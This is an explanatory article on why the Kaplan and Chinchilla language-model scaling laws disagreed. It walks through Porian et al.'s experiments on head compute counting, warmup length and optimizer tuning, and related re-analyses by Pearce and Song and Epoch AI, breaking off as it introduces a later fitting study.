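# Porian et al. (2024) on why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws disagreed

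## The two scaling laws and the gap between them

A scaling law in machine learning is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. Developers can usually afford to train a very large language model only once, so they plan by training many small ones, fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating. In 2020 a group working mostly at OpenAI published a law for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2022 a group at DeepMind published another, with a very different division. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement to particular choices in the first group's procedure.

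### Size, data and compute

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. At a loss of 3 nats, the correct token typically gets a probability of about 5 percent, compared with about 14 percent at 2 nats.

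The compute budget, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in training, and it can be estimated closely from N and D. Nearly all the computation in a transformer, the type of network studied here, is multiplication by matrices of parameters. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so making a prediction takes about 2N operations. Working out how the parameters should change takes about twice as many, because each layer then needs two matrix multiplications, one to pass the error signal to the layer below and one to find the change in its own parameters. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND for the whole run.

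With C fixed, D = C/6N, so doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can train on. A model that is too small cannot capture the patterns in its data, however much data there is, while one that is too large uses up the compute budget before it has trained on enough text to make use of its parameters. The compute-optimal size, N*, lies between these extremes and gives the lowest loss for that budget. Both groups described it with a power law, N* ∝ C^a, but they disagreed about the value of a. The optimal number of tokens grows as C^(1−a), and the number of tokens per parameter as C^(1−2a). That ratio is the same at every scale if a is 0.5, and shrinks as budgets grow if a is larger.

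The embedding is a model's first layer, which looks up a vector for each token, and the head is its last, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. In each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens and then its parameters are adjusted. The batch size is the number of tokens in a batch, and the learning rate sets how large the adjustments are. The learning rate rises from near zero to its peak during warmup, the opening phase of training. Learning rate decay then lowers it, often along a cosine curve. An IsoFLOP curve plots loss against model size for models trained with the same compute. It is U-shaped, with its lowest point at N*.

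### The Kaplan law and its two exponents

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving the embedding and head out of the count. Their text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 23 billion tokens in all. Most runs used batches of 524,288 tokens, a warmup of 3,000 steps and a cosine decay to zero over 250,000 steps. The group then asked which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute, and the answer grew quickly with the budget:

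N* = 1.6 × 10⁹ × (C / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.88

The divisor is one petaflop/s-day, the number of operations a machine performs in 24 hours at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Under this law, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 7.6 times as large on only 1.3 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and advised training very large models and stopping well before the loss levels off.

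Kaplan and colleagues did not, however, think 0.88 should be used for planning, because nearly all the runs behind it shared one batch size, which they knew distorted the result. Earlier work had found that doubling the batch nearly halves the number of training steps needed when the batch is well below a critical size, but wastes most of the extra tokens when it is far above that size. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical size rises as the loss falls. It is roughly 2 × 10⁸ / L^(1/0.21) tokens for a loss of L, or about 94,000 tokens at 5 nats and 1.1 million at 3 nats. The shared batch size of 524,288 tokens was therefore far too large for the small, weak models but reasonable for the better ones.

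To correct for this, they estimated the compute that each run would have needed to reach the same loss with a small batch:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

where B is the batch size in use and B_crit the critical one. At 5 nats the correction divides the compute by 6.6, and at 3 nats only by 1.5. The small runs move a long way down the compute axis and the large runs hardly move, so the same growth in model size now stretches over a wider range of compute and the slope is gentler:

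N* = 1.3 × 10⁹ × (C_min / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73

Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88 and estimated that better-run experiments, which they had not carried out, would give 0.73. They said that predictions should use the adjusted trend, and later writers have mostly adopted it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), for example, lists their exponent as 0.73 in a table of published exponents. Porian and colleagues start from 0.88 instead, because repeating the original runs should produce that number. The choice changes the size of the gap to be explained, because 0.88 is 0.38 above an exponent of 0.5, while 0.73 is 0.23 above it.

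OpenAI's GPT-3 came out a few months after the Kaplan law, and Porian and colleagues count it among several models whose size the law influenced. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the Kaplan experiments. Brown, Mann and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), trained GPT-3 and seven smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The law seems to have influenced the general direction more than the exact figures. GPT-3's training budget was about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, for which even the adjusted law gives some 520 billion parameters, three times what OpenAI built.

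### The Chinchilla law

The largest language models tripled in size in the two years to early 2022, but the amount of training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) listed the largest models of the day, including Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind's own Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion. GPT-3 and Gopher had between one and two training tokens for each parameter.

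Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that these models were too big for their budgets. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and counted the embedding in both size and compute. They then estimated the size exponent in three ways. First they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave a = 0.50. Next they drew IsoFLOP curves for nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, fitted a parabola to each and followed the lowest points, which gave 0.49. Lastly they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

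L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. B is now a fitted constant, no longer a batch size. Substituting D = C/6N and minimising the loss gives a = β/(α+β). If the two penalties shrink at similar rates, α and β are close and a is near one half. Their fit gave 0.46, though Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found faults in it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

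An exponent of about 0.5 means that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The first of the three methods puts the optimum at 8 billion tokens for a model of 400 million parameters and 205 billion tokens for one of 10 billion, hence the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. IsoFLOP curves on two other datasets gave similar exponents, 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who also cares about the cost of running the model afterwards has reason to train a smaller model for longer.

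### One budget, three answers

To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its compute budget, calculated as C = 6ND, was 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about 6,800 petaflop/s-days. For that budget, the raw Kaplan law gives a model size of 1.6 × 10⁹ × 6,800^0.88, or about 3.8 trillion parameters. Dividing the budget by six times that number gives 26 billion training tokens. The second row below shows the results of the same calculation with the adjusted law.

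| Law | Size exponent | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, as measured | 0.88 | 3.8 trillion | 26 billion | 0.007 |
| Kaplan, adjusted | 0.73 | 820 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Chinchilla | about 0.5 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The largest of these models is 54 times the size of the smallest, almost entirely because the laws have different exponents. At a budget of one petaflop/s-day, the three laws give 1.6 billion, 1.3 billion and 0.85 billion parameters. These are within a factor of two of one another, so an experimenter working at that scale might not have noticed a problem.

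The adjusted Kaplan law is written in terms of C_min, which the table's Kaplan rows set equal to C. But a run at the critical batch size uses twice its minimum compute, and setting C_min to C/2 gives about 490 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues appear to have used C/2, since the 4.68 billion parameters they derive from the law for 10²¹ FLOPs match half that compute. Kaplan and colleagues also did not expect their trends to hold indefinitely. They calculated that their compute and data laws would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and Chinchilla's budget is well inside that range.

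### Chinchilla against Gopher

Gopher was a convenient comparison for Chinchilla because DeepMind had trained it with about the same compute and on the same collection of text. Gopher had four times as many parameters and was trained on roughly a fifth as many tokens. Chinchilla did better on almost all the tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 percent, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 percent. Chinchilla also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues had both scores. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it took much less compute to run.

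This comparison used a single pair of large models, and they differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (the procedure that turns error signals into parameter changes), a slightly different tokenizer and more precise storage of its weights. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried the new optimizer and the extra precision on a model with 680 million parameters, those changes alone improved it. They also ran a smaller, better-controlled experiment. Using 10²¹ FLOPs for each model and the same batch size and learning rate, they trained one with 2.80 billion parameters, close to the optimum under their own law, and one with 4.74 billion, close to the optimum under Kaplan's. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

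The second rule worked better, which was reason enough for anyone training a model to switch to it, but nobody had yet shown why the first study had reached a different answer. Both groups had trained the same general kind of network on web text and fitted the same kind of curve, but the cause could still have been the architecture, the data, the training procedure or the analysis. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the learning rate schedule, but they had not shown that changing the schedule would change the exponent.

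## The training runs that removed the differences one at a time

Porian and colleagues first trained models much as Kaplan's group had and got a similar exponent. They then corrected suspected faults one at a time, re-estimating the exponent after each correction. Once they had counted the computation in the output head, shortened the warmup and tuned the optimizer for each model size, the exponent was 0.497, almost exactly the Chinchilla value. Matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run made little difference, although Hoffmann's group had thought it important.

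### How they measured the exponent

Porian and colleagues analyzed more than 900 training runs. Their models followed the design of Llama, Meta's openly released models, and came in 16 sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, counting the head but not the embedding. They ran every experiment on two datasets. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens from Reddit and resembles Kaplan's training data. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and resembles the web text that made up roughly half of Hoffmann's training data.

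Porian et al. used twelve compute budgets, doubling from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and drew an IsoFLOP curve for each. Each curve had only a few noisy points, so they repeatedly added random noise to the losses, interpolated a smooth curve and recorded the model size at its minimum. The median of these sizes was their estimate of N*, and the spread measured its uncertainty. They then fitted a straight line to log N* against log C, giving less weight to the more uncertain estimates. The slope is the size exponent, a.

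| Setup | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Size at Chinchilla's budget, RefinedWeb | Size at Chinchilla's budget, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan reproduction | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Head counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion | 695 billion |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion | 287 billion |
| Decay added | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion | 195 billion |
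| Optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion | 99 billion |

The final setup has no learning rate decay, so its exponent should be compared with the 0.602 for shortened warmup rather than with the 0.571 directly above it.

To reproduce Kaplan's result, Porian et al. copied his batch size, warmup and decay, and excluded the head from both model size and compute. Kaplan's measured exponent of 0.88 lies inside the 95 percent interval for OpenWebText2 (0.82 to 0.90) and slightly above the interval for RefinedWeb (0.82 to 0.85). Kaplan's group never published its raw data, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 238 data points from this reproduction as a substitute.

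The reproduction also makes differences in architecture and dataset unlikely explanations. A newer architecture and a different dataset still gave a high exponent, and later runs with the same architecture and datasets gave a low one.

### Counting the head

The embedding's lookup takes almost no computation, but the head multiplies a vector by a large matrix for every token, which is most of the computation in a small model. Kaplan's group left out both. They had found that scaling trends were more consistent across networks of different depths when they excluded the embedding parameters. Their models also used one shared matrix for the embedding and the head, and Porian and colleagues suggest this may be why they left out the head's computation as well.

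The error is much larger for small models. The smallest model in the study has 5.17 million parameters with the head and 0.33 million without it, so leaving out the head understates its compute by a factor of almost 16. The largest model loses only 8.4 percent of its parameters, which understates its compute by a factor of 1.09. Small models therefore appear to be much smaller and use much less compute than they do, which steepens the line through the optimal sizes. Correcting the count lowers the exponent from 0.835 to 0.706 on RefinedWeb, with no change to how the models are trained.

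The formula C = 6ND leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in the text. Including that part raises the effective size of these models by 10 to 21 percent. This proportion varies little with model size, so it should hardly affect the slope. When Porian and colleagues repeated the analysis with this compute included, the exponents were close to the original values, at 0.717 with the output head counted and 0.505 after the final change.

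### Warmup longer than the training run

Kaplan's warmup lasts 3,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 57 million parameters trains on only 1.15 billion tokens, so it would finish with its learning rate still rising. The same is true of the eight smallest models in the study. The 5-million-parameter model would stop after about 7 percent of the warmup.

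A small model can do better by training until warmup has raised its learning rate to a useful level, which inflates the optimal number of tokens at small budgets. At larger budgets the warmup is already over, so the optimal number of tokens grows slowly from its inflated starting point. Most of the extra compute goes into model size, which therefore scales with a high exponent. Porian and colleagues point out the same pattern in Kaplan's plots, where the optimal number of steps is close to or below 3,000 for many budgets.

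Porian et al. corrected the warmup by running it for as many tokens as each model has parameters. The exponent fell from 0.706 to 0.602, and the range of optimal token-to-parameter ratios across the compute budgets narrowed from 9–232 to 7–50. To check the rule, they trained a 108-million-parameter model on about 2.1 billion tokens with seven warmup lengths. A warmup equal to the model size gave a loss of 3.532 nats. The best length, twice the model size, gave 3.528, and a warmup of 16 times the model size, about four-fifths of the run, gave 3.586.

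More recent work suggests that this rule is adequate but not optimal. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained models of 60, 100 and 350 million parameters on up to 16.8 billion tokens, with many combinations of warmup length and peak learning rate. A short warmup was enough at low peak rates, but at high rates the best warmup often grew with the length of the run. Their best runs spent 23 to 39 percent of training on warmup, or 14 to 68 times as many tokens as the model had parameters. They explain that a longer warmup slows early progress but removes some errors that would shrink only slowly at the full learning rate.

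So a long warmup is not necessarily a mistake. Kaplan's was a problem because its fixed length was longer than many of the small runs. Topollai and Choromanska also found that the choice of warmup can change which learning rate looks best, so it is risky to tune one while holding the other fixed, as Porian's group did. In their experiments, though, a warmup of about 10 percent of the run was on average only 0.013 nats worse than the best one tested. Topollai and Choromanska did not estimate a size exponent, so it is unknown whether tuning the warmup jointly with the learning rate would change it.

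### The learning rate decay hypothesis

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the disagreement on the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's group lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve that took about 130 billion tokens to finish, and used losses from partway along it as the results of shorter runs. A model whose learning rate has not yet come down has a higher loss than one trained with a schedule of the right length. Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have, which Hoffmann's group said "eventually contributes to the conclusion" that model size should grow faster than data. To support this, they stretched the cosine curve to as much as five times the length of the run. The final loss was clearly higher when the curve was more than 25 percent longer than the run.

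The wrong learning rate decay would also change the scaling law only if it moved the lowest point of the IsoFLOP curve. To do that, it would have to raise the loss more for some model sizes than for others at the same compute budget.

Porian and colleagues tested this by giving every run its own cosine curve, with the learning rate falling to 1 percent of its peak exactly when training ended. In their initial reproduction the rate had hardly decayed, because the optimal runs never exceeded 10 billion tokens, by which point Kaplan's schedule lowers the rate by less than 1.5 percent. Giving each run its own curve required training about seven models from scratch for each compute budget, which roughly doubled the compute used in the experiment. The exponent moved only from 0.602 to 0.571. They then reached 0.497 with a constant learning rate, so decay was neither sufficient nor necessary to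 recover the Chinchilla exponent.

Porian et al. did not estimate an exponent from runs that combined learning-rate decay with tuned settings. Hoffmann's experiments come close to filling that gap, since they used decay throughout and their two most direct methods gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.50.

Decay still matters in practice. It lowered the loss considerably, and by more at larger compute budgets. In Porian and colleagues' smaller tests, a 108-million-parameter model reached 3.53 nats with a constant learning rate and 3.44 with cosine decay, even though the constant-rate run had a better-tuned batch size and learning rate. Decay is still worth using when training the final model, but developers can leave it out of the small experiments used to choose that model's size. With a constant rate, the loss at any point in a run is also a fair result for a shorter run, so one run can provide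 results for several budgets.

How wrong Hoffmann's group was depends partly on what they meant by the learning rate schedule. A schedule normally includes the warmup, and shortening the warmup lowered the exponent by about 0.10, so their hypothesis was partly right if it covered both warmup and decay. Porian and colleagues conclude that it was about decay, because the supporting experiment varied only the decay and later writers understood it that way. The original wording favors this reading, since Hoffmann's group mentioned the 130-billion-token cosine curve but not warmup. However, they called the schedule a contributor, and they also attributed the disagreement to their larger models, because the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss curves slightly with scale. A contribution of 0.03 is compatible with what they wrote, though far too small to explain the gap.

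### Batch size, learning rate and β2

Counting the head and shortening the warmup still left the exponent about 0.10 too high. The remaining error came from using the same optimizer settings for every model. With batches of 524,288 tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model finishes training after only about 200 parameter updates.

Porian and colleagues searched for better settings with 642 runs on models of up to 221 million parameters. The best batch size grew with the model and the best learning rate fell. They rounded the trends to

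batch size = 160 × (N / 108 million)^(2/3) sequences

learning rate = 0.0047 × (N / 108 million)^(−1/3)

where a sequence is 2,048 tokens. The original settings, 256 sequences and a learning rate of 0.003, are close to what these formulas give for a model of 220 million parameters. For the 5-million-parameter model, the batch was about 13 times too large and the learning rate about a quarter of what it should have been. With the tuned batch of 20 sequences, that model takes about 2,500 steps instead of 200. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had earlier published similar formulas, and its batch sizes agree with these to within 60 percent, although its learning rates differ by a factor of two or three.

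The search did not work properly until they also changed β2, a setting of the AdamW optimizer. AdamW keeps a running average, v, of each parameter's squared gradient (the gradient, g, is the error signal for that parameter) and divides the parameter's adjustment by the square root of v. At each step

v ← β2 × v + (1 − β2) × g²

so β2 determines how quickly the optimizer forgets old gradients. At 0.95 the average covers roughly the last 20 steps, and at 0.99 roughly the last 100. Each gradient comes from a single batch, and small batches give noisy gradients. An average over 20 of them can be far from the true value, which makes some adjustments much too large and others much too small. Averaging over more steps smooths out the noise.

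Language model developers commonly set β2 to 0.95. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), for example, uses this value in an AdamW baseline with batches of 32 sequences. Porian and colleagues found it too low for batches of 128 sequences or fewer. When they considered only runs with β2 at 0.95, the best batch size stopped shrinking for the smallest models and the trend no longer held. They used 0.99 for models of up to 149 million parameters and kept 0.95 for larger ones.

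With all three settings tuned, the exponent was 0.497 on RefinedWeb, with a 95 percent interval of 0.49 to 0.50. The optimal ratio was between 14 and 16 tokens per parameter at every budget, whereas the uncorrected reproduction had given ratios from 8 to 1,536. On OpenWebText2 the exponent was 0.518. Porian et al. had done no tuning on that dataset, so the settings were not just fitted to quirks of RefinedWeb.

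In this search, performance got worse again when the batch became too small. This puzzled Porian and colleagues because researchers had generally believed that any batch below the critical size works equally well if the run sees the same number of tokens. They suspected that β2 needed further tuning, and later work supports them. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) proposed keeping the optimizer's memory constant in tokens rather than in steps, which means changing β2 to β2^(B′/B) when the batch size changes from B to B′. When they applied this rule to an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, the difference disappeared. In their own tests on a 30-million-parameter model, with the settings tuned for each batch size, the model trained well even with a batch of one sequence.

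If β2 is 0.95 at 256 sequences, the rule gives about 0.996 at 20 sequences, higher than the 0.99 that Porian's group used for their smallest model. The best batch sizes they found may therefore partly reflect a coarse choice of β2, and the two-thirds power in their formula may not be a general law. Marek and colleagues did not study how the optimal model size grows with compute, so their results do not change the exponent of 0.497.

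### Does the order of the corrections matter?

The exponent on RefinedWeb fell by 0.338 in all, with 0.129 from counting the head, 0.104 from shortening the warmup and 0.105 from tuning the optimizer. Later papers usually repeat the list of causes without the shares, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) does. The shares could be misleading, because a correction's effect may depend on which others are already in place. For instance, a long warmup with a fixed number of steps does more damage to a run of 200 steps than to one of 2,500.

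One further experiment tests whether order matters for tuning. Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer settings but brought back the long warmup and left the head out of the count again, which gave an exponent of 0.717. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent by about 0.12 when it comes first and by about 0.10 when it comes last, so its share depends little on the order. Counting the head and shortening the warmup together lower the exponent by 0.233 if they come before tuning and by 0.220 if they come after. But nobody has shortened the warmup while still leaving out the head, so the split between these two changes is less certain than the figures of 0.129 and 0.104 suggest.

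The same experiment explains Kaplan's second exponent. Training with suitable batch sizes gives almost the 0.73 that Kaplan's group had calculated, so their batch-size adjustment was about right, but it did not correct the faults involving the head and the warmup. Those two faults account for the disagreement that remains between 0.73 and Chinchilla's exponent. Porian and colleagues note that Henighan and others also got results close to 0.73 in a 2020 follow-up study, in which they tuned the smaller models but kept the long warmup and left out the head.

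### Was the answer built into the tuning?

During the search for optimizer settings, every model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. The chosen settings might unfairly favor that ratio, in which case the experiment would have recovered the Chinchilla law partly because the settings were tuned at the ratio the law predicts.

Porian and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. They had recorded losses throughout each run of the search, so they could work out the best settings for shorter training, down to 2 tokens per parameter, and how much their chosen settings had raised the loss. The increase was less than 0.01 nats for models above 15 million parameters trained on more than 10 tokens per parameter. They subtracted the estimated increase from each measured loss and fitted the exponent again, using the eight smallest budgets, for which they had enough data.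 The exponent fell from 0.483 to 0.457, so ideal tuning would move the result further from Kaplan's. When they left out the two smallest budgets, the same correction raised it from 0.489 to 0.500.

The bias does not explain the drop from 0.602, since removing it does not bring the exponent back up. However, the check is weaker above 20 tokens per parameter, where the search had no data. For ratios from 20 to 30, Porian et al. assumed that the penalty mirrored the one below 20. The exponent also varies from 0.457 to 0.500 depending on how the smallest models are treated. This range is wider than the published interval of 0.49 to 0.50, which reflects noise in the measured losses but not choices like these.

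### The limit of scale

All three faults affect small models most. For the 901-million-parameter model, the head is only about 8 percent of the parameters, and Kaplan's warmup would be only about 9 percent of a run at 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models are also less sensitive to the batch size and learning rate. The same mistakes would therefore have distorted the exponent less in a study of much larger models. This may be one reason Hoffmann's group, whose models mostly had more than 500 million parameters, got a lower exponent without tuning every size as carefully.

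These experiments are about as large as Kaplan's, which is the right scale for finding out what went wrong there, but they are weaker evidence about very large models. Chinchilla's compute budget is 23,000 times the largest one Porian and colleagues used to fit the exponent. Over that range, raising the exponent by 0.01 raises the predicted model size by about 10 percent. The exponents from the two datasets, 0.497 and 0.518, give 77 billion and 99 billion parameters for the same budget.

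## What algebra and re-analysis of published data add

Pearce and Song (2024), working independently of Porian and colleagues at about the same time, explained part of the disagreement using published formulas and model sizes. Their paper, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, estimates the exponent Hoffmann's group would have found if it had left out the embedding parameters, as Kaplan's group did, and had studied models as small as Kaplan's. The estimate is 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73.

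### A power law that bends

The derivation starts from the loss formula that Hoffmann's group fitted to its runs, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Here N is the total number of parameters and C = 6ND the total compute. Let n be the number of parameters without the embedding, and c = 6nD the compute calculated from it. Pearce and Song relate the two sizes by

N = n + ωn^(1/3)

where ω is a constant. The cube root comes from the shape of a transformer. Its width is the length of the vector it uses for each token, and n grows as the depth times the square of the width. If depth and width grow in proportion, n grows as the cube of the width. The embedding holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it grows only in proportion to the width, or as n^(1/3). The Chinchilla models fit this pattern well. When Pearce and Song let the data choose the power, it came out at 0.34, with ω at about 47,500.

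With that value, a model with 790 parameters outside the embedding has about 440,000 in it. The two counts are equal at about 10 million each, and when there are 1.58 billion parameters outside the embedding, the embedding adds only 3.5 percent.

The number of training tokens is the same under either count, because D = C/6N = c/6n. Only the size penalty changes when the formula is rewritten in terms of n and c:

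L = E + A/(n + ωn^(1/3))^α + B/(c/6n)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the budget at which each size is optimal:

c = 6n × (n + ωn^(1/3)/3)^(−1/β) × (n + ωn^(1/3))^((1+α)/β) × (βB/αA)^(1/β)

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The sums in the brackets bend this line, so the size exponent depends on where one measures it. For very small models, nearly all of N is embedding, the size penalty falls as n^(−α/3) instead of n^(−α), and the exponent is β/(α/3+β). For very large models, the embedding is negligible and the exponent is β/(α+β). With α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, the slope of the curve is as follows.

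| Parameters without the embedding | Local size exponent |
|---|---|
| Limit for very small models | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 |
| 2 million | 0.98 |
| 10 million | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 |
| Limit for very large models | 0.51 |

Kaplan's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, which covers almost the whole bend. To find the single exponent that a study of this range would yield, Pearce and Song used the formula to generate loss curves for 20 models within it. They took the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted a straight line. The slope was 0.74 with Hoffmann's published constants and 0.78 with constants that other researchers later re-estimated.

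Pearce and Song then trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, on text from books. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. Both values came from the same runs, so the difference was due only to how they counted parameters. But five models spanning a factor of six in size are weak evidence for an exponent, and these models are unusual. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an embedding of just 16 numbers per token takes 0.8 million parameters, so the smallest model must be almost entirely embedding. The context length was also only 16 tokens.

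In the same five small models, the exponent depended on the training procedure. It was 0.58 with a single learning rate for all five and 0.49 with the best rate for each. Adding one cosine decay per model lowered it to 0.46. Training each model for six different lengths, with a separate decay for each length, raised it back to 0.49, although Hoffmann's group had expected this change to lower it.

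### How much does counting explain?

Pearce and Song's experiments support several of Porian's conclusions. Leaving parameters out of the count raises the exponent substantially, learning rate decay hardly matters, and poor tuning can add about 0.1 to the exponent. The two studies differ on how much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla comes from parameter counting. In Pearce and Song's calculation, it accounts for the whole gap between 0.5 and 0.73. In Porian's runs, counting the head lowered the exponent by 0.129, out of a total drop of 0.338.

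The studies differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain Kaplan's adjusted 0.73, and Porian's group the raw 0.88. But they also disagree about 0.73 itself. Porian and colleagues needed two faults, the missing head and the long warmup, to produce roughly that number, while Pearce and Song get it from the first alone. If the warmup also contributed, the counting error alone should give less than 0.73, but Pearce and Song's estimate is slightly higher. The range of model sizes does not seem to explain the disagreement, because Pearce and Song's formula also gives 0.74 to 0.78 for the sizes and vocabulary of Porian's models.

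A more likely reason is that the simulation applies Hoffmann's formula far outside the range of its data. The constants were fitted to models with tens of millions of parameters or more, while the smallest simulated model has less than half a million, including embeddings. The simulation also uses Chinchilla's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Using Kaplan's vocabulary of about 50,000 would move the bend to models about twice as large. Counting was probably the largest fault behind the 0.73, but the calculation does not show that it was the only one.

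This method also could not have found the warmup problem. It starts from Hoffmann's results and changes how the parameters are counted, so a fault in how Kaplan's group trained its models does not affect the calculation. Finding such a fault takes new training runs in which researchers can remove it and measure the effect. The algebra does explain why the parameter-counting error fades with scale and roughly where. Even with the five small models included, Pearce and Song used about a thousandth of the compute that Porian's group did.

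The studies also use different names for what Kaplan's group left out. Pearce and Song call it the embedding, and Porian's group calls it the head. In a model that uses one matrix for both, as Kaplan's did, counting all the parameters gives the same total as counting the head but not the embedding. Porian's models have two separate matrices, and counting both would raise the smallest model's count from 5.2 million parameters to 10 million. Pearce and Song argue that the embedding should be counted because it stores learned information about language. Hoffmann's group seems to have used more than one convention. According to Porian and colleagues, it included the computation in the head and in attention for its first two estimates of the exponent, but for the fitted formula it apparently ignored attention and counted the embedding.

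### Errors in the Chinchilla analysis

Pearce and Song's derivation is only as accurate as the formula it starts from. Hoffmann's group fitted that formula incorrectly, which is why the fitted exponent of 0.46 was lower than those from their other two methods.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data for 245 runs from a figure in Hoffmann's paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point, and used the point's color to read its loss to within about 0.01. After dropping five runs with very high losses and almost no training data, they fitted the formula again and got an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. The confidence interval in Hoffmann's paper was only 0.001 wide. An interval that narrow would have required around 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500.

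Hoffmann's group later confirmed the cause. Its fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a run of 100 billion tokens. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The new fit implies about 20, so all three of Hoffmann's methods now agree. However, it makes Pearce and Song's match with Kaplan slightly worse, because the corrected constants give 0.78.

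In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer and colleagues report another inconsistency. Hoffmann's paper lists the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models, but the standard formula applied to those dimensions gives counts 3.6 to 15.2 percent lower than the listed ones. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the standard four reproduces 44 of the 50 listed counts. Schaeffer's group repeated the fit with all three sets of counts, and the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

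They also distorted the parameter counts deliberately to test how robust the result was. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the recommended ratio but keeps it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number distorts the result more, because it changes a small model's count by a large proportion and a large model's hardly at all. Subtracting 40 million parameters from every model, nearly the entire count of the smallest, lowered α to 0.20. Adding 40 million raised it to 0.48, while β showed no clear trend. If β is 0.37, those values give size exponents of about 0.65 and 0.44. Kaplan's omission of embedding parameters resembles the subtraction, although a real embedding grows slowly with the model, and it also raised the size exponent.

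### Fitting choices that change the answer

The Chinchilla law holds despite these errors, but fitting a loss formula is less robust than the agreement suggests. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) fitted Hoffmann's formula to the reconstructed Chinchilla data, to Porian's runs, and to runs of their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, varying one choice at a time.

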